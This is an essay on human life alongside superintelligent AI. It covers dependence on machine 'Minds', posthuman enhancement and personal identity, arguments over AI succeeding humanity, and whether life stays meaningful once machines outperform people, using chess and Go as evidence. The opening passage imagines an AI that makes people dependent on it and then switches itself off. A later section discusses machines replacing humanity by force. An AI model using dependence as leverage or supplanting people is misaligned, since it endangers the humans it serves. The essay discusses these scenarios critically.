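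The Minds could get their way without violence. Stock, in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, imagines an AI that spends a century helping people hand over their transport, factories, food and power supplies, then one day switches itself off, and the world goes dark. Stock doesn't expect this to happen, but his story shows how dependence alone could put people at a machine's mercy. People would be in a stronger position if they kept the skills and equipment to survive without the Minds. It would also help to have many Minds with different origins, so that some might resist if others turned against people.

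Unlike Banks's Culture, which has no money, Musk's plan would depend on money at first. Banks argued for a planned economy in which ordinary citizens have a decisive say in setting the goals. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk's vision of the future* reports that Musk wants governments to send people cheques as a "universal high income" and expects money to become irrelevant within a decade. Until money becomes irrelevant, whoever controls the machines and the government could stop the cheques.

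### Would you still be you?

People might avoid dependence by becoming post-human themselves, through genetic changes, implants or emulation. In "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" (2008), Bostrom calls someone posthuman if their capacity for healthy life, cognition or emotion greatly exceeds what any present human could reach without new technology. He argues only that some ways of being posthuman would be very good for us, and accepts that others might be terrible.

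His argument starts from things people already value. We want to stay healthy and understand more, and someone who loses her memory to dementia loses something important. It would be surprising if the benefits of better memory or health stopped exactly at the limits of human biology. Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test in 2006. They ask anyone who thinks it would be bad to raise some ability whether it would be good to lower it. If she rejects both changes, she should explain why the present level is the best.

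Agar gave an explanation of this kind in his books *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). He accepts moderate enhancement but opposes changes that take people far beyond present human limits, because much of what we value is valuable to beings like us. He uses sport as an example. We can imagine running a marathon as a champion does, pacing ourselves and getting tired, so the achievement means something to us. We would have no such connection to the performance of a robot that covered the distance in a few minutes. Similarly, a posthuman could be better at friendship or mathematics by some objective measure and still have lost what we cared about in them.

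Bostrom can reply that children are in much the same position. A six-year-old can't see the appeal of a long conversation about politics and may be horrified to learn that she will give up her toys, but we don't conclude that she should stay six. Agar, however, distrusts the approval of someone who has already changed. In Jack Finney's novel *The Body Snatchers*, people turn into emotionless copies of themselves and recommend the experience to everyone else. Their recommendation is worthless because the change also altered how they judge it.

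So the person's approval afterwards can't settle the matter. It is better evidence if she also approved beforehand, could stop along the way, and kept most of what she had valued. Bostrom sets similar conditions for surviving the change. He thinks a person could keep her identity if the new abilities were added gradually to the old ones, she freely chose each step, and she kept her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships.

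Gradual change can still leave hardly anything of the original person. Suppose a woman keeps 90 per cent of her memories, desires and habits through each decade of enhancement. After a century she has 35 per cent of the originals (0.9¹⁰), and after five centuries about half of 1 per cent, yet she never notices a moment at which she stops being herself. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters is how strongly her later self is connected to her earlier one, and that we shouldn't look for a hidden fact about whether she has survived. This connection can fade by degrees. Ordinary ageing has a similar effect, since a woman of eighty may have little in common with the girl she was at eight.

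Moving a mind to a computer raises a sharper problem, because the mind could then be copied. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a conscious patient's brain layer by layer with a computer simulation. The patient can compare each simulated layer with the original before the surgeon removes it, and eventually her whole mind runs on the machine. But the surgeon could run a second copy of the simulation. Both copies would remember being her, but they would be two different people, so they couldn't both be her.

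Agar doubts that taking the risk would be wise. If the simulation isn't conscious, the patient has died and left behind a machine that claims to be her. And if medicine can by then keep her body healthy for a very long time, she has much less to gain by moving. This is a good reason for a healthy person to wait, but a much weaker one for somebody who would otherwise die that week.

Becoming post-human might not let people keep up with AI either. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Alexander points out that surgeons could implant swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, teams of strong players and computers could beat computers alone. Alexander expects any similar period for merged minds to end before merging becomes possible, so the first people to merge would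 still be behind AI, just by slightly less. This is a serious objection to merging as a way of keeping control, but not to Bostrom's reason for becoming post-human, which is that the life itself might be better.

People who changed could also endanger those who didn't. A fair version of this future would have to let people refuse and then protect them from neighbours thousands of times more capable.

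### Heirs or conquerors?

Moravec expected the machines to advance beyond where people could follow. He called them our "mind children" and thought they would work for us for a while, then leave to seek their own fortunes while we faded away like aged parents. He saw this as close to a natural succession. Sutton also welcomes it, but he argues separately that it will happen and that it is good.

He gave the argument for inevitability to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in four steps:

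1. Humanity has no government or shared view that could decide how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Restraint is more plausible than the first step implies. Scientists have cloned sheep, dogs and monkeys, but there is no confirmed case of a cloned human baby, even though there is no world government to forbid it. AI is much more profitable than human cloning, however, so this precedent is only slightly reassuring. The last step is doubtful when applied to people, since the cleverest rarely govern. It fits relations between species better, since people control the lives of most other large animals.

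Even if all four steps hold, they show only that more intelligent beings will become more powerful. Sutton counts enhanced humans among the possible successors, and the argument doesn't imply that ordinary people would die out. His prediction would come true in the Culture, where people survive in enormous numbers.

His separate case for welcoming succession starts from the view that the universe has passed through great stages, from dust to stars, planets and life, and now to designed beings. Animals can produce intelligent offspring without understanding how intelligence works, whereas designers who understood it could change it deliberately. Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, calls AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development and says we should therefore embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But the fact that something is inevitable doesn't tell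 us whether it is good. For example, the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable.

Sutton also told Patel that any change should be voluntary. That fits badly with his claim that succession is inevitable, because a choice is only voluntary if people can refuse it. He might mean that individuals should be free to choose their part in the change, even if humanity can't stop it. He thinks the world's present state is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to replacing it. Patel replied that people in Russia in the 1900s also had good reason to want change, but should have asked what kind they would get. He also questioned how much it matters whether we regard the machines as our offspring, since Nazis were human and we wouldn't want to hand them the future on that basis.

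Schmidhuber's view is similar to Sutton's. In a 2012 talk that Romero quotes, Schmidhuber advised people to think of humanity as "a small stepping stone" towards greater complexity and to be content with that. Romero is not content with that role and says he is on humanity's side. Some supporters of succession call this preference prejudice. At Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital minds.

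Alexander answers the charge of prejudice by imagining an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth. The aliens are more advanced than us and presumably have hopes too, but he expects even Page would want people to fight back. He argues that wanting to survive is no more prejudiced than a Native American wanting English colonists not to wipe out his people. He could more easily accept successors that did not replace us by force.

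Alexander also asks what the successors would be like. If they weren't conscious, there would be nobody to enjoy anything they built. Bostrom compares such a world to a Disneyland without children. Conscious minds can be miserable, so the successors would also need some joy in their lives. Variety seems to matter too, since most people would consider a trillion copies of one pleasant afternoon, repeated forever, a poor replacement for human history. Alexander would also like the successors to be separate individuals who care about art, science and philosophy. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have a practical reason to study physics but no reason to write music.

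Someone who cares only about pleasure could be satisfied with the trillion afternoons, so not everyone will accept this whole list. But nobody yet knows how to tell whether a machine meets even the first requirement. Replacing humanity couldn't be undone, while waiting a century would lose only one ten-millionth of a future that lasted a billion years. For the successors' sake alone, that delay would be worthwhile if it raised their chance of having good lives by more than about one in ten million.

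Once we knew that the machines would be happy and varied, the main remaining question would be what happened to people. If people died out because they freely chose to have few children, nobody would have violated their rights, though something would still be lost, as when the last speaker of a language dies. If the machines killed people or deprived them of what they needed to live, the machines' happiness would not excuse it. There is no obvious need to choose between human and machine life, since Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would leave room for both.

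## Would human lives still be worth living, and interesting to the people who live them?

Suppose people survive and have all they need, but other minds can do every task better than any person. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) calls this condition "post-instrumental" because human effort no longer serves any practical purpose. He also assumes that technology can reshape human nature at will, and asks what people would then live for.

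Losing paid work would be only part of the change. Retired people still exercise, study and look after their grandchildren, usually for practical reasons as well as enjoyment, and better technology could remove the practical reasons. A pill might keep a woman as fit as running does, and a machine might rewire her brain so that she woke up speaking Italian. Bostrom told Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, that such a machine would have to read billions or even trillions of connections between her brain cells, work out what they encode, and change them without disturbing her other memories or her personality. Until a superintelligence can do that, she will have to study Italian to learn it, and after that she would study it only for enjoyment.

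The Independent reports that Bostrom proposes five "rings of defence" against futility:

1. People could feel intense pleasure all the time, through safe changes to their brains.
2. They could give that pleasure worthwhile content, for example by enhancing their minds enough to appreciate quantum physics.
3. They could do things for the sake of doing them, like going for a walk.
4. They could set themselves artificial goals, such as climbing Everest on foot.
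5. They could keep up ties that call for a particular person, by caring for someone they love, making her a present by hand or honouring a grandmother's last wishes.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander reads Bostrom's suggestions as answers to people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. Someone who is content with pleasure needs nothing else. Someone who wants to achieve something can climb Everest. Technology won't spoil the achievement if she keeps to the rules, because landing a helicopter on the summit, as a pilot did in 2005, doesn't count as climbing the mountain.

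Someone who wants to make a difference to other people is harder to satisfy. Bostrom suggests that a friend could give her a real reason to climb a mountain by pledging to be sad unless she reaches the summit. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* describes the general idea as a "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs something from her personally. Alexander finds the pledge a little gimmicky and thinks playing for a team that a whole community cares about would be a more natural version.

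Alexander also doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could predict exactly how much anyone would lift after two years of ideal training, a weightlifting contest would have no suspense, which would be a serious problem for spectators. But most people who run marathons already know they won't win, and many can predict their own time to within a few minutes.

### Pleasure and interest

Boredom should be the easiest part of the problem, since the same technology could switch it off. Suppose a man rewires himself to love watching paint dry. He would no longer be bored by it, because he would want to keep watching, but many people would still call his life uninteresting. Bostrom therefore treats interestingness as a separate value, which a life can lack however pleasant it is.

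Besser (2023), in *The Interesting and the Pleasant*, also separates the two, but in a different way. She argues that interesting experiences, like pleasant ones, are worth having in themselves, but that their value is distinct. A film about a massacre can be interesting without being pleasant, and a warm bath is the reverse. She places this value in the experience itself, so brain technology could presumably supply it along with pleasure. The man with the paint lacks something only if a life can be worse in a way that the person living it never notices, which people dispute and no technology would settle.

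If interest does matter in Bostrom's sense, it might run out. He suggests that someone might exhaust what she can get from Shakespeare after a few decades but keep enjoying tea. Her 162,330th cup, on her 200th birthday, may be worth as much to her as one she drank a century earlier. He also notes that by one measure life is most interesting in infancy, when a toy xylophone can be a revelation. Discoveries may become so scarce that people ration them. He told Bi that a very long-lived person might save some mysteries for a special occasion, like the last bottles of a good champagne.

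A huge population could also leave people with no new ways to be interesting. About 8,000 people today share a trait that occurs in one person in a million. In a population of a trillion, a million people would share it. Bayesian Investor reports in *Deep Utopia* (2024) that Bostrom spends many pages on whether long lives and astronomical numbers of people would exhaust the opportunities to be interesting, and admits to coming away confused. The worry matters only to someone who wants to be original compared with everyone else alive. A woman who falls in love for the first time doesn't find it less interesting because billions of people have done it before her.

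### Three hundred years at the age of 42

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would inevitably become tedious. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at the age of 42 for three hundred years. According to *Life Is Good* in The Philosophers' Magazine, she has lost all interest in her life and refuses a second dose that would give her another three hundred years. Williams thought that everything that could happen to her and "make sense to one woman of a certain character" had already happened.

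Tanyi (2013) presents the argument as a dilemma. If Elina's character stays the same, she will eventually use up everything that could mean anything to a person like her. If her character changes enough for new things to matter, the woman who enjoys them will have aims that mean nothing to the present Elina, who then has no reason to look forward to those new things.

The second half of this dilemma is weaker. Like the six-year-old who will one day give up her toys, Elina could have good reason to grow into someone with different interests, especially if each change made sense to her at the time.

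The American philosopher John Martin Fischer disputes the first half. He accepts that people have no reason to repeat some pleasures, such as climbing a mountain only to prove that they can. But people can keep enjoying good food, music, sex and prayer if they space them out, though anyone would tire of doing nothing else. Fischer also thinks Williams asks too much of an endless life, since ordinary lives contain plenty of boredom and are still worth living.

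In a later article with Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin, Fischer distinguishes desires about one's own experiences from desires about other people. Wanting to eat a warm biscuit is the first kind, and wanting one's child to enjoy it is the second. This suggests another reply to Williams, since a mother who had tired of biscuits and even opera could still want to see how her daughter's life turned out.

Williams can answer that a pleasure might return ten thousand times and still not return forever. Nobody has tested this, and his argument depends heavily on the word "forever." A person with fixed abilities can complete only so many different projects, and an infinite life would outlast them all. But even a superintelligence could hardly offer anyone an infinite life, because the stars will eventually burn out. The practical question is whether someone could enjoy a thousand years, or a million.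 Forgetting would help, since a woman who remembered little of her third century could enjoy rereading many of the books she read then.

### How many challenges are there?

Yudkowsky approaches the same problem by asking how many worthwhile challenges exist. His theory of fun begins with *Singularity Fun Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a web page that he later replaced with a series of essays. He uses the Rubik's Cube to illustrate how learning is fun but uses up the novelty that makes it fun. Someone who has never seen one can learn several deep ideas by solving it, such as using a fixed sequence of moves to swap a few pieces without disturbing the rest. She learns much less from a second cube, and a larger cube is mostly more of the same.

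Like Schmidhuber's more capable learner, a cleverer mind exhausts a given problem sooner but can take on problems that were beyond it before. A chimpanzee may spend years on tasks that would bore a person in an hour, but it can't enjoy a Rubik's Cube. Yudkowsky uses the term "Fun Space" for the range of enjoyable challenges, which lie between the trivial and the impossible, and concludes that this range grows with intelligence.

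In *Complex Novelty*, a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky tests the idea against Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. The character Peer has written more than three hundred comic operas, contributed to higher mathematics and studied the brain for 67 years. He now makes table legs and is completely satisfied doing it, with 162,329 finished so far. (Bostrom's cup of tea is number 162,330, presumably as a nod to Egan.) Yudkowsky finds this horrifying because the last leg taught Peer nothing that the earlier ones hadn't. One reader pointed out that Peer took up carpentry because software picks his passions at random, not because he had run out of better things to do.

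Yudkowsky thinks a mind would be ready to move to a higher level of intelligence long before it had tried everything at its present one. The number of problems a mind can represent roughly doubles with each extra bit of description. He argues that there would still be more than enough enjoyable problems even if their number grew far more slowly, say with the square of the mind's level of intelligence.

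This is convincing for a mind that stays at one level, but a growing mind also works faster. Suppose a mind at level N can enjoy N² challenges, so that moving from level 1 to 2 adds three new ones, moving to level 3 adds five, and so on. At a steady pace, each level would last longer than the one before. Now suppose the mind could get through two challenges in its first year of growth, and that its speed doubles at every further level. The time it takes, in years, is:

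3/2 + 5/4 + 7/8 + 9/16 + … = 5

A mind that kept doubling its speed would get through an endless supply of challenges in five years. No real mind could do this, but the calculation shows that the size of Fun Space alone doesn't guarantee a lasting supply. The mind would also have to control how fast it grew. Yudkowsky suggests one natural limit: it should grow no faster than it can make sense of what it has learned.

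Yudkowsky also considers whether deep insights might run out. As evidence against this, he mentions the Busy Beaver numbers. Each is the number of steps taken by the longest-running program of a given size that eventually stops, on a very simple type of computer. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and in 2024 an online collaboration proved that the fifth is 47,176,870. No single method can find them all, which suggests that mathematics will always need new ideas. He calls this suggestive rather than conclusive, and admits that few people would want to spend eternity studying slightly larger programs.

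A harder objection, from another reader, is that if people could copy insights from one brain to another, an insight would feel like a discovery only to the first person to have it. Learning it slowly would then be a pretence, and solving an arbitrary new puzzle would be no better than carving another table leg. This assumes that learning is worthwhile only when it is necessary. Few people who do crosswords would agree, since they choose to work out answers that are already printed at the back of the newspaper.

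Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, try to state the theory more exactly. They treat fun as a relation between a mind and a piece of information. The mind must be able to understand the information, and must either be encountering it for the first time or enjoy working through it. Euclid could have had both kinds of fun when he proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers. About two thousand years later, Leonhard Euler already knew the result but could still enjoy finding a different proof. Ziesche and Yampolskiy admit they can't prove that the supply of fun is infinite. Their definition is also too broad to rule out Peer's life. Making table legs counts as fun because he enjoys making each one, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to explain why that isn't a good way to live.

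### Chess and Go since the machines won

Chess players have lived with superior machines since Deep Blue's victory in 1997, and today a free program on a phone can beat anyone alive. This evidently hasn't discouraged people from playing, as the game has become far more popular since then. Chess.com, the largest chess website, reported 100 million members in December 2022 and more than 200 million in 2025, though many of those accounts must be inactive. Much of the growth came from the pandemic and the 2020 television series *The Queen's Gambit*.

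Audiences don't seem to care much about the standard of play either. Chess programs play far better than humans, but their tournaments attract a small fraction of the viewers that human tournaments do. In 2021 a Chess.com tournament for online celebrities, many of them near-beginners, drew hundreds of thousands of viewers at its peak. Viewers could see people they liked get nervous, blunder and recover.

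The record is more mixed in Go, a board game of surrounding territory with stones. DeepMind said that more than 200 million people watched its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in history, in March 2016. Go has not since had a boom like the one in chess. Lee retired in 2019, telling the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated".

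Other professionals kept playing, and they improved. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves, taken from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the superhuman program KataGo selected its own best move and estimated the player's chance of winning with either one. The smaller the difference, the better the human move. The researchers also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen earlier in their records.

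The quality of play had barely changed in 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also left familiar sequences earlier in the game. The new moves improved most:

| Type of move | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

The figures are differences in the chance of winning, in percentage points, relative to the other moves in the earlier period. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 points per move would add up to roughly 18 points against an opponent who hadn't improved. New moves used to be clearly worse than the rest, and are now almost as good.

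Shin and colleagues checked whether players had just memorised the program's moves. About 40 per cent of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the moves that didn't match improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 per cent of games had reached a new position by move 21. When the researchers added 600,000 moves from games the program played against itself, and treated them as if they had been played before 2016, the rise in new human sequences hardly changed. University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* describes a separate study of nearly 750,000 moves, which also found that players made better decisions when they drew on the programs' strategies.

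All professionals gained access to the programs at about the same time, so there is no comparison group, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether new moves caused the improvement. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the fear that a greater mind must make a subject dull for lesser ones, since the programs showed Go players that the game held more possibilities than they had thought.

Chess programs have also made the opening less interesting for some players. Top players now memorise long opening sequences that programs have checked, and some complain that this part of the game has become a test of memory. One response has been to change the rules. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row into one of 960 starting positions, so players have to think from the first move.

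Games are a poor guide to most other activities because nobody needs the result of a game. People hold chess matches for the sake of playing, so a player who secretly uses a program defeats the purpose of the match as well as cheating. A patient, however, wants the surgeon, human or machine, who is most likely to cure her. She would be horrified if a hospital banned better machines so that its surgeons could enjoy a challenge.

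Science lies in between. A researcher who wants to understand something can learn from a machine as the Go players did, and mathematicians may spend years finding a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But a researcher who wants to be the one to cure a disease will lose that chance once a machine cures it.

Politics also differs because people vote partly to get good decisions and partly because the decisions bind them. A machine that chose better policies would therefore give citizens only part of what they want from voting. Politics is also where people would lose the most by treating their part as a game, since those who depend on others for everything need some power to protect themselves.

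Chess players also don't depend on chess for everything they want in life. Most of them have jobs, as well as families and friends who rely on them. Nobody knows whether games would be as satisfying if they had to replace useful work entirely.

### Best, interesting or needed

Lee's remark expresses a view that many ambitious people share, that an activity loses its point once one can't be the best at it. As a general standard for a worthwhile life, this would rule out most people, since most of the eight billion alive are not the best in the world at anything. A village pianist doesn't usually give up when she hears a recording by a great one. The philosopher Gwen Bradford argues in *Achievement* (2015) that an achievement owes much of its value to the difficulty of the process, even when the result is worth little. On that view, climbing a mountain can keep much of its value after a machine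 has flown to the summit, because the climb is still hard for the person doing it.

A subtler worry is that humanity as a whole would lose its central place. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky says the Minds overshadow the humans in Banks's Culture. He would rather people stayed the main characters in the story of intelligent life, with no higher beings above them. One reader replied that he didn't care who the main characters were as long as the story continued. Losing first place could be a real loss, especially to people who had hoped to shape history, but they would still have friendship, music and most of what fills an ordinary day.

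A life's worth also doesn't depend on whether a greater mind finds it interesting. If a superintelligence found people dull, it would only mean that it had nothing more to gain from watching them. A toddler can still enjoy a picture book that bores her father by the fifth reading. Some people do want to matter to something greater than themselves. Religious believers, for example, generally hope that God loves them, but few worry about whether he finds them interesting.

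The desire to be needed is a more serious concern. People often describe retirement or their children's departure as a loss even when they are comfortable, and unemployment makes people unhappier than the drop in income can explain. But the unemployed may not be missing the feeling of being needed. In 2014 the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb reported that long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although their daily lives hardly changed. They were no more useful than before, but nobody expected them to have a job any more. If that is typical, much of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to meet a shared expectation, which could disappear along with the jobs.

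Being needed also requires that somebody lack something. A doctor may miss the days when patients depended on her, but she would be wrong to wish smallpox back. In 2002, Yudkowsky considered a world with no danger, where nobody could save a loved one's life and people could help each other only by finding something the other person badly wanted and couldn't get alone. He thought elaborate social games might provide such cases, though the losers would have to mind losing. He was also willing to let altruism become rare, as long as everyone had at least one chance at it.

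People can need a particular person even when they don't need her to do anything for them. Bostrom told Bi that relationships are among the most likely sources of purpose in a world where machines do everything better. A robot might be more patient than a boy's mother and better at explaining fractions. But if it replaced her, he would lose something even if it looked exactly like her and he never noticed, because he wanted her in particular.
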